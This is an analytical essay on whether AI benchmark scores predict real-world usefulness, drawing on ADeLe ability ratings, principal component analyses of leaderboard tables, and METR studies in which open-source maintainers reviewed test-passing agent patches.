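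Suppose a model would succeed on 50% of tasks everywhere, and extra training raises this to 90% close to each public benchmark. If those neighbourhoods make up 20% of a deployment, its success rate in that deployment is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, or 58%. The model would still score about 90% on every public benchmark, and adding more public benchmarks wouldn't reveal the gap if developers trained near those as well.

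This calculation assumes that the extra training has no effect further away. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests something similar in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He says that companies have to choose what to include in reinforcement learning, and that people who want good scores at a model's release take inspiration from the evaluations, probably without meaning to. If models also generalise poorly, that could explain much of the gap between their scores and their usefulness.

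Sutskever illustrates the gap with a model that fixes a bug by introducing another, then fixes that one by bringing back the first. To explain how such a model could still score well, he compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competitive programming problem they can find and generate variations.

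The comparison explains why a score can mean different things for different test takers. If both students get the same mark, an employer can't tell from the mark alone which one to hire, but can tell from the hours each spent practising. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills relies on much the same idea. But the story doesn't show that practice harmed the first student, or that models resemble either student. Sutskever himself says he isn't sure why models make such odd mistakes.

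Patel points out a complication, which is that models are pre-trained to predict enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning. A model's apparent talent may come from that text, much as the student's comes from practice, so even a model that needed little reinforcement learning to do well on a benchmark might not be like the student with 100 hours. Patel also distinguishes two remedies. Developers could keep adding more varied environments, or they could find a way for a model to learn from one environment and improve at others. In terms of the manifold, adding environments fills the gaps one at a time, while better generalisation lowers *L*.

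Filling the gaps between training tasks may work well where tasks vary in only a few ways. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, describes competition mathematics as surprisingly low-dimensional, so models can solve new problems by interpolating between familiar ones. With enough practice problems, every new contest question would be close to a familiar one. The review finds that progress in 2025 is consistent with developers expanding training to cover more tasks, without models generalising very far beyond it.

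The review includes a rough check of whether models are becoming more uneven. It uses ADeLe, a system that rates a model on a set of separate abilities, and reports the standard deviation across those abilities:

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across abilities | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Share of abilities that fell from the previous model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

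These figures give the training explanation only modest support. Karpathy calls o1 the first demonstration of a model trained with verifiable rewards, but most of the increase in unevenness came earlier, between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and o1 was no more uneven than GPT-4. The change at o3 fits the explanation better, but o3 is only one model. The spread across broad abilities also doesn't measure *L*, because a model could be strong in mathematics and weak in social reasoning while its success changed gradually across the tasks in between.

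### A map of image-classification tasks

Researchers have tried to measure the geometry of tasks directly, though in a much simpler setting than office work or software development. In *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on different sets of image categories, such as dogs, vertebrates or instruments. They described each network by the probabilities it gave to every category for every test image. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this description takes about ten million numbers per network.

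They then measured how far apart two networks, *u* and *v*, were in their predictions. If *p*ᵤ(*c*) and *p*ᵥ(*c*) are the probabilities that the networks give to category *c* for one image, the distance for that image is

−ln Σ √(*p*ᵤ(*c*) *p*ᵥ(*c*)),

where the sum runs over all categories, and the overall distance is the average over images. Two networks that agree exactly are at distance 0. With two categories, if one network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the distance is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51.

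Three dimensions preserved 80.02% of the structure of these distances among 2,430 points. This supports the idea that a low-dimensional structure connects different tasks, but less strongly than it may appear, because many of the points come from the same training runs and so resemble one another. The sample consists of 1,830 snapshots of just 30 runs, five for each of six tasks, and 600 points that lie on averages of those runs. In an experiment with a different training method, the figure was only 40.96%.

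Training on some categories also carried over surprisingly well to others. Ramesh and colleagues measured a network's progress along the shortest path from uniform guessing to the correct answers. A network trained only on 118 breeds and types of dog made 63.38% as much progress on the whole of ImageNet as one trained on all 1,000 categories, and a network trained on a random third of the categories made 92% as much. Varied training thus helped more with new categories than narrow training did, which supports Patel's suggestion of more varied environments. However, progress on this measure is not the same as accuracy, and the researchers used labelled examples of the new categories to build a new final layer for the network, help that systems usually don't get when tested on a benchmark.

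Image classification is weak support for a manifold of real-world competences. In every task, a network labels a photograph from the same collection, and each photograph has one label that counts as correct. Real-world tasks such as handling a vague ticket, negotiating with a supplier and reviewing literature differ in both format and standard of success. Also, the low-dimensional object that Ramesh and colleagues describe is made up of networks' predictions during training, not tasks, and they did not measure whether one finished system's success changes smoothly from task to task.

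### The problem of distance

Even in this simple setting, the distance between two tasks was hard to measure because it depended on the direction. Adapting a network trained on animals to vehicles generally gives a different distance from adapting one trained on vehicles to animals. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing both networks on a larger task that included all the categories, but there is no obvious larger task that includes both fixing a payment system and calming an angry customer.

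An evaluator might call two real-world tasks similar because their descriptions use similar words, because they require the same skills, or because training on one improves performance on the other. These measures can give different results. For example, two tickets with nearly identical wording may need completely different fixes.

The choice of distance can also decide the result in advance. If tasks count as close when the same people can do both, people will look smooth almost by definition, and any system with a different pattern of strengths will look fragmented. A distance based on how AI systems perform might make people look fragmented instead. Karpathy makes a related point when he approves of a drawing that shows human intelligence as jagged too, in its own way. In the extreme case, an evaluator could define the distance between two tasks as the difference in a system's success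 on them. Every system would then satisfy the smoothness condition with an *L* of 1, so the condition would be useless for prediction.

The metaphor can also become empty if it is used to explain any result. If a model succeeds at an unfamiliar task, a believer in fragmentation can say the task was near something in the training data, and if it fails, that the task fell in a gap. Ruthenis comes close to this argument when he says models seem to generalise because people have a poor grasp of which solutions the training data contains. He may be right, but outsiders can rarely inspect that data, so he needs to say beforehand which tasks are far from it.

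### Observations that would test the idea

The manifold picture makes predictions once researchers define the distance between tasks before seeing results. They could take tasks that a person and an AI system both do well, change them in small steps, and record how quickly each one's success rate falls. Each version needs repeated attempts or several similar tasks, because a single attempt can only pass or fail and so can't show a gradual decline. If the AI system's success rate fell no faster than the person's, the claim that AI systems' competences are more fragmented would be wrong for that kind of task. *RealSWE* made one such change by shortening issue texts, but did not compare the results with those of human programmers.

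Another test is whether results on nearby tasks predict results on new ones. A forecaster could hide some tasks, estimate a system's success on each from its nearest neighbours, and compare the errors with those from guessing the system's overall average. If the neighbours gave no improvement, either competence would be too jagged to forecast or the distance measure would be a bad one. Existing results already count against extreme fragmentation, in which competences would be isolated points with no pattern. *AI in 2025* reports that ADeLe's profiles predict performance on unfamiliar tasks with an AUROC of 0.8. Given one task the model passes and one it fails, the method rates the passed task as more likely to succeed about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many results would still be hard to predict with this method.

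To test Karpathy's account, evaluators could instead write private tasks at various distances from public benchmarks and use human results to match them for difficulty. If developers train near benchmarks and the gains stay local, models should do clearly better on private tasks close to a public benchmark than on equally difficult ones further away. The gap should also be wider after a model's reinforcement learning than before it. If scores on both kinds of task rose by the same amount, the training would have raised competence broadly, even if its environments closely resembled the tests.

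## Evidence from tables of scores: how many abilities benchmarks measure

Developers and evaluators have published thousands of benchmark scores, which researchers can analyze without running new tests. They put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and ask how many separate abilities would explain the differences between models. If one ability explained nearly all of the differences, a few benchmarks might be enough to rank models even for untested work, but if there were many abilities, a model's rank on the tested benchmarks would predict its rank elsewhere less reliably.

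### From a table to a few components

The usual method is principal component analysis. The researcher rescales each column to have a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component. The second is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

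Suppose three benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.8. The first component weights them equally and has an eigenvalue of 2.6, which leaves 0.2 for each of the other two. It therefore holds 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. Effective dimensionality summarises the eigenvalues λ in one number:

(Σλ)² / Σλ² = 3² / (2.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 9 / 6.84 ≈ 1.3.

Three uncorrelated benchmarks would give 3, and three that ranked and spaced the models identically would give 1. If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the formula becomes *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²). With a correlation of 0.8, thirty benchmarks give only 1.53, and adding more cannot raise the result above 1.56.

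The result describes differences between the models in the table, so a different set of models can give a different result. Suppose three benchmarks measure the same ability, but each score also includes a quirk specific to that model and benchmark. If the ability has a variance of 4 across models and the quirks have a variance of 1, the correlation between any two benchmarks is 4/5 = 0.8 and the effective dimensionality is 1.3. If we keep only the strongest models, whose ability has a variance of 1, the correlation falls to 1/2 and the effective dimensionality rises to 2.0, although the benchmarks still measure one ability.

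### One general factor and some "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The second component explained barely more variance than in random tables of the same shape, and the remaining components looked like noise.

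Models with high values on the second component are relatively good at operating a computer and doing simulated office tasks, but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five with the lowest values were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI then asks whether the general factor is "deep" or "contingent", two possibilities that would produce much the same table of scores. If it is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. If it is contingent, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers raise them all at the same time because customers want all of them.

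The two worlds lead to different forecasts for work outside the table, though. Suppose no developer has trained models to check building plans against fire regulations. In the deep world, a model that improves on every benchmark should also get better at checking plans. In the contingent world, it might not improve until a developer pays for the right training data.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, although they might spend the money even if training on one task helped with many others. A better test would be whether a new benchmark of something unusual correlates with the general factor, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they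 can't see its training data.

Another weakness of the analysis is that most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. Such estimates can make a table look more regular than it is, so the true second component might be larger.

In 2026 other researchers extended the index from one ability to four and added groups of people as test-takers. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do about as well as chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale can't rank people and these models correctly on both tests. In the extended index, each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The four abilities that emerged were solving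 abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long agentic tasks, and answering the kinds of questions found in older question-answering tests.

The extension predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did, but the abilities it identified are less certain. Only 6% of the table was filled in, about six scores per test-taker, and at first repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that a new release probably improves on the last one in its family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. The contrast between people and models is more convincing than the count of four abilities, and it shows that a table of models alone can hide a dimension on which most models differ from people.

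### Giving every model the same preparation

Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may come from differences in what each model was trained on. To remove these differences, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained a separate copy of each of 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks' own training examples, then tested it on that benchmark. This gave them 1,464 trained models.

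The study compared each pair of benchmarks using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without the extra training, τ averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order on average, assuming no ties. Even benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, often ranked models differently. With the extra training, the average τ rose to 0.76, or 88% of model pairs in the same order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

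The first component then explained 86% of the variance, or 93% within one family of models. At 86%, the effective dimensionality can't be above about 1.35. The extra training doesn't seem to have created this ranking of the models. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before the extra training also tended to do better on the benchmarks after it.

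In Epoch AI's terms, this suggests a deep factor in how well models can learn a task and a contingent factor in what they can do when released. That is somewhat reassuring for a company that plans to train a model on thousands of its own examples, but a team that uses a model as released will still get results that depend on what the developer chose to train it on. Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to deploy.

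The experiment also covers a narrow range of work. Most of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and each has at least 1,000 practice examples with known answers. Vague requests rarely come with such examples. Zhang and colleagues excluded six candidate benchmarks for anomalies in training, such as no improvement in more than 20% of the models. This may have removed some benchmarks whose results would have differed from the rest. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest models would behave the same way.

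### The general factor over time

Later models tend to be better at everything, and this alone makes benchmark scores correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the general factor comes from this trend. Nineteen models released since 2023 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in these scores, compared with a typical 40–60% for people's scores on mental tests. After he subtracted the part of each score predicted by the model's release date, the share was still 77%, so steady progress over time does not fully explain the general factor.

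Krakauer also argues that the factor has begun to break up as developers train models to reason at length before answering. His evidence is the share of variance in the first component within each period, using four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share in first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
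| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure depends on only four models, so one unusual model could account for the drop. When Krakauer instead added models to one growing table, the share stayed above 90%. He also reports that the effective dimensionality of the five core benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9. However, the eigenvalues he gives for all 19 models (4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03) yield an effective dimensionality of only about 1.2.

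He also argues that specialised abilities lie beneath the general factor. When he removed the first component, the correlations between the remainders of the scores were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the component would produce this result even without specialised abilities. If the component weights five benchmarks almost equally, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark means a negative one on at least one other. When the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25.

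Some pairs went against this pattern. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59 after the removal, and school arithmetic correlated with short programs at 0.53. These pairs may reflect real specialisation, though 19 models are too few to be confident of this. Krakauer calls his results provisional for the same reason.

### Wang's "blind spot"

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, finds more dimensions by concentrating on the stronger half of the models on each leaderboard:

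| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Effective dimensionality, all models | Effective dimensionality, stronger half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| Extended version | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |

Few people choosing a model consider the weaker half, so the stronger half matters more to them. Wang's interpretation is that the gap between small and large models explains most of the variation in the full table, and that other abilities become visible once the weak models are removed.

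That may be partly right, but a value of 4.8 does not mean there are about five abilities. Twelve benchmarks that share a single ability, with a correlation of 0.37 between every pair, would give the same value. Choosing models with similar overall ability lowers correlations in this way, as in the example with quirks. The scores do seem to have some structure beyond a single ability, because the second component separates benchmarks that rely on reasoning from those that rely on knowledge. The LiveBench figure is the least certain because it comes from only 19 models.

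A wider choice of benchmarks raises the effective dimensionality. Wang obtained 7.12 from Epoch AI's data on 49 models and 31 benchmarks, which cover areas such as coding, writing and images. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's analysis. If one component holds half of the variance, the effective dimensionality must be below 4, and if it is 7.12, no component can hold more than about 37%. The analyses may have used different benchmarks and models or handled missing scores differently. Either way, estimates of how many abilities benchmarks measure differ even for data from one organisation.

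In another test, Wang randomly split the extended leaderboard's 12 benchmarks into two sets of six, and repeated this 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the two sets had different top models, and an average of 2.83 of the top five models differed. Small differences in scores can change the leader because many models are close competitors. The top two of the 148 models were only 0.07 standard deviations apart. The result is a good reason not to pick a model just because it is first on a leaderboard. Wang suggests reporting groups of models that the benchmarks can't reliably separate. A buyer could then try several from the top group on their own work.

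Wang's most dramatic figures come from a theorem that treats each model's abilities as a solid shape and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. The theorem limits how much two shapes can differ when all their measured widths match. It assumes the shapes are convex, meaning they have no dents, though Wang argues that dents could only make the hidden differences larger. With *m* benchmarks and *d* dimensions, the limit is roughly proportional to *m*^(−1/(*d*−1)), so halving it in five dimensions would take 16 times as many benchmarks.

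For the Open LLM Leaderboard, the limit is 21.2 units, 123 times the gap between the top two models. Wang concludes that no number of extra questions on the same benchmarks could settle their order. But all the shapes in this calculation lie inside a ball of radius 5.05 units, so no two can be more than 10.1 units apart, and a limit of 21.2 rules nothing out. The calculation also uses angles between 1.88 and 2.10 radians, although Wang's formula can't produce an angle above 1.57 radians (90 degrees).

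The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and these figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The dimension counts and the random divisions are more reliable, since they need neither the theorem nor the assumption of convexity. According to Wang, BenchScope, a 2026 preprint by Sha and Zhao, independently found low effective dimensionality in suites of language-model benchmarks. Wang adds the theorem and a method for choosing which benchmarks to keep. With this method, seven of the 12 benchmarks captured 90% of the variance, so an evaluator could drop the other five and lose little of the information in the table, though that information doesn't include anything the 12 benchmarks fail to measure.

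### Rating the tasks instead

All these counts depend on which models are in the table, which the ADeLe Team regards as a basic flaw. An ability that every model has, or that none has, creates no differences between models, so no component can capture it. Suppose all current agents fail 95% of the tickets that require them to ask a colleague for missing information. The column for those tickets would be nearly constant, and the analysis would not detect this weakness even if it mattered more to the software team than any other.

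The team notes that earlier studies found different numbers of factors in language models' scores. One found three, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. The team attributes the disagreement to changing populations of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. Psychologists had an easier task because the structure of people's abilities is stable over time, but they still needed decades to assemble a varied enough set of tests.

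The objection is sound, but the ADeLe Team goes too far when it says that a model can't have one to three underlying abilities and also be jagged. Components describe differences between models, so they can't reveal gaps that all the models share.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by choosing the abilities beforehand. Its system, ADeLe, rates each task on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). Sixteen of the scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, or fields of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two rate how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it.

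GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and discussed them until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the questions. A model's level on a scale is the demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions that mainly demanded natural science, and its level was 4.3. If the set had contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the model's average score would have fallen below 40%, but its level would have stayed the same. Levels are therefore less sensitive than average scores to the mix of easy and hard questions.

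Comparing a model's levels with a task's demands gives a simple forecast. A model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second ability isn't high enough. For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each language model. It used the task's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and learned from the model's past successes and failures. They tested these predictors in three ways:

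| What the predictor had not seen | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The individual questions | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.04 |

AUROC measures how well the predictor separates passes from failures, and guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. An error of 0.04 is small, but it is an average, so the error on particular benchmarks can be larger.

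A model's average score has an AUROC of 0.5 here, because it gives the same forecast for every question. Among predictors that used the text of the questions instead of the ratings, a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained for the purpose did about as well as ADeLe on familiar tasks. Its AUROC fell to 0.79 on unseen tasks and much further on unseen benchmarks. ADeLe's accuracy dropped most for models trained to reason at length. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make those models fail.

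Other accounts have overstated the accuracy. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on new questions within familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the percentage of forecasts that are correct. On unseen tasks, the model's AUROC was 0.85.

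ADeLe adds a measure of task similarity that researchers fix before they see the results, which the idea of a manifold of competences lacked. Two tasks are close if they have similar demands, and the forecasts show that this closeness helps predict success. The choice of 18 scales is less important, since Zhou and colleagues got comparable accuracy from just six of them. Their results therefore don't show that models have 18 independent abilities.

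In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) stress that each profile uses only one model's results, so it doesn't change when other models enter the comparison. This answers the objection about changing populations, but a profile still depends on the available questions, since it can't show much about demands that those questions rarely make.

The ratings can also be used to check benchmarks against their makers' claims. For each of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team listed the abilities it was supposed to measure and those it did measure, then calculated what share of all the listed abilities were in both groups. The highest share was 40%, for SciBench, a benchmark of scientific problems. Nine benchmarks, including one called "Reasoning", scored 0%. These results depend on the team's scales and on its standard for measuring an ability well, which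 requires questions at a range of difficulty. But they give another reason why two benchmarks with different names might correlate, since both may depend on demands that neither name indicates.

The most important limit for deployment is the type of task. The "unseen benchmarks" were sets of text questions with checkable answers, and few involved interaction or adapting to new information. None of the scales directly rates how much of the specification is missing. A predictor could therefore do well on every held-out benchmark and still mispredict how a model will handle a two-line request from a user who hasn't decided what they want. The 15 models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that newer models and agents need an updated version.

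### Work without a column

Correlations among benchmarks, however high, don't show that any benchmark correlates with work nobody has scored. Suppose we add a fourth column to the three benchmarks that correlate at 0.8, recording the share of a software team's tickets that each model resolves. If this share correlates equally with each benchmark, that correlation could be anything from −0.93 to 0.93. With a hundred more benchmarks of the same kind, the range would still be about −0.90 to 0.90.

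A strong negative correlation is hard to believe, since better models are unlikely to be worse at tickets. But correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 are both believable, and we can't tell from the benchmark scores which is closer to the truth.

Measuring how even one benchmark correlates with real work would help a great deal. If the team found that the share of tickets resolved correlated at 0.8 with the first benchmark, its correlation with the second would have to be between 0.28 and 1. Correlations between benchmarks are then useful because they let the team use what it has learned about one benchmark to draw conclusions about the others.

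Wang compared model rankings from accuracy benchmarks, from people's votes between two models' answers, and from a language model acting as a judge. The rank correlations averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.60 to 0.83, with between 10 and 31 models in each comparison. Votes are closer to real use than a multiple-choice test is, but a person can prefer an answer without finding it usable at work. Wang accepts that the analysis concerns what benchmarks can distinguish and does not support claims about deployment.

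Even if benchmark scores correlated perfectly with performance on real work, they would only rank the models correctly. As in the earlier example of scattered failures, all the models could still do far worse on the tickets than on the benchmark. To find out whether the best model is good enough to use, someone has to grade its real work.

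## Experiments that grade the same work by tests and by experts

An agent may resolve fewer of a team's tickets than its benchmark score suggests because the tasks differ or because the team's reviewers are stricter than the tests. To isolate the effect of the grading method, researchers can run the tests on patches an agent has already written and have experts review the same patches. The tasks and the work are identical, so any difference in the results comes from how the patches were graded.

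The tests can go wrong in two ways. A false pass is a patch that passes the tests but that experts would reject, and a false failure is one that fails the tests but that experts would accept. The gap between the two success rates is

pass rate − acceptance rate = share of false passes − share of false failures.

False passes and false failures partly cancel in the test score. If tests wrongly pass 30% of all patches and wrongly fail another 10%, the score is only 20 points too high, even though the tests misjudged 40% of the patches. Experts make mistakes too, so a good experiment also measures how consistent they are.

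### A first comparison on 18 issues

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared grading by tests with grading by experts on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The issues came from METR's trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers, and had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests those developers had written for their own solutions. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

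The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% margin of 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged whether the projects could merge them, that is, add them to their code, without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was good enough, and each had at least three of the five kinds of fault that METR looked for:

| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
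|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed the tests usually did what the issue asked, but they had the other faults about as often as patches that failed. Only four patches passed, though, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points of that group's rates.

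The small number also limits what we can infer from "none of 15" about false passes, because only four of the 15 had passed the tests. If 60% of passing patches were good enough to merge, the probability that all four would be bad is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The result therefore rules out only merge rates above about 60% for patches that pass. The reviewers were also METR staff who knew that an agent had written the code.

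METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four passing patches mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original work took. A patch that no reviewer would accept can therefore still save time if checking it doesn't take too long. The estimate is rough because the researchers compared each patch with the human solution but didn't carry out the repairs.

### Maintainers review 296 patches

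In March 2026, METR published a much larger comparison in which the reviewers were maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For the main analysis, METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the tests and counted the rest as rejected.

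METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from a model, though they may sometimes have guessed. It asked them to review the patches as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This favoured the models, since inadequate tests were the one fault that all four passing patches had in the earlier study. The maintainers also couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

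Maintainers sometimes reject good patches. To measure how often, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time gets a corrected rate of 50%. The test scores need no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

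After the correction, merge rates were 24.2 points below test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. On the corrected figures, 42% of the patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge, which METR describes in its summary as "roughly half".

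The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR treats the 68% as exact. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. The gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and grow to about 30 if it were 81%. In both cases, the test scores clearly overestimate the merge rate.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad ones, the share of passing patches unfit to merge would be 49% instead of 42%. On the other hand, maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches because these are part of their own projects. That would make 68% too high and the corrected merge rates too low.

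Some of the rejections were surely matters of taste, so METR also tried a more lenient standard. Maintainers had rated how close each patch came to being mergeable, and METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' success rates were still only about half their test scores, so small objections to nearly mergeable patches don't explain the gap.

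Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem, faults that better tests could in principle have caught.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether pytest's larger gap comes from an unusually demanding project or a demanding reviewer.

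The maintainers graded more generously than METR's staff had in the first study, but they also had easier material. The human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the first study, and four of the five models were different.

### Whether merge rates have risen

Later models passed the tests more often, but it is much less clear that maintainers would merge more of their patches. METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time:

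| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about one-sixth as long when experts graded the work as when tests did. The exact values are unreliable because SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into a few broad ranges of length and has few very short or very long ones, so METR had to extrapolate. But every model had a longer horizon when graded by tests.

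Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the standard error is 5.5 points and the result isn't significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

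A slower rise in merge rates than in test pass rates also wouldn't show that newer models' passing patches are worse. Suppose 42% of passing patches are unfit to merge, whichever model wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about 32% of the tasks, so the gap between its pass rate and its merge rate would be 0.42 × 32, or 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on about 66%, so its gap would be 28 points. The gap would widen by 15 points in little more than a year, more than enough to explain METR's trend, even though the quality of passing patches hadn't changed.

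One critic of the study went further and argued online that merge rates hadn't risen at all since early 2025. He left out one model at a time, fitted a pattern to the other four, and measured how well it predicted the missing one. A rising line had a mean squared error of 0.0129, a single upward step 0.0117, and a flat line did best with 0.0100. He concluded that language models had not improved at programming for more than a year.

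The differences between these errors are small, with typical misses of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, and they come from only five models. The method also puts the straight line at a disadvantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in mid-2024 and the other four models in 2025, so whenever the critic left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the line had to extrapolate back several months from four models released close together. Sampling error alone is about 6 points for each corrected merge rate. A rough calculation from the release dates suggests that, with errors of that size, the flat line would do better on average unless the true merge rate had risen by more than about 15 points over the period.

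So the data can't distinguish a flat merge rate from a modest rise. They don't support the conclusion about programming ability either, because a model can improve without producing more mergeable patches. METR found that Claude Opus 4 had barely more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its unsuccessful patches were closer to being usable because they now passed the tests and their only problem was poor code quality.

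Other readers objected to the choice of models, which mixed the developers' strongest with mid-sized ones and stopped at Claude Sonnet 4.5, just before releases that many programmers considered a clear improvement. The critic replied that people had also reported such improvements throughout 2025, when the merge rates showed none. Having maintainers review newer models' patches in the same way would provide better evidence than either side's impressions.

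### One attempt and no feedback

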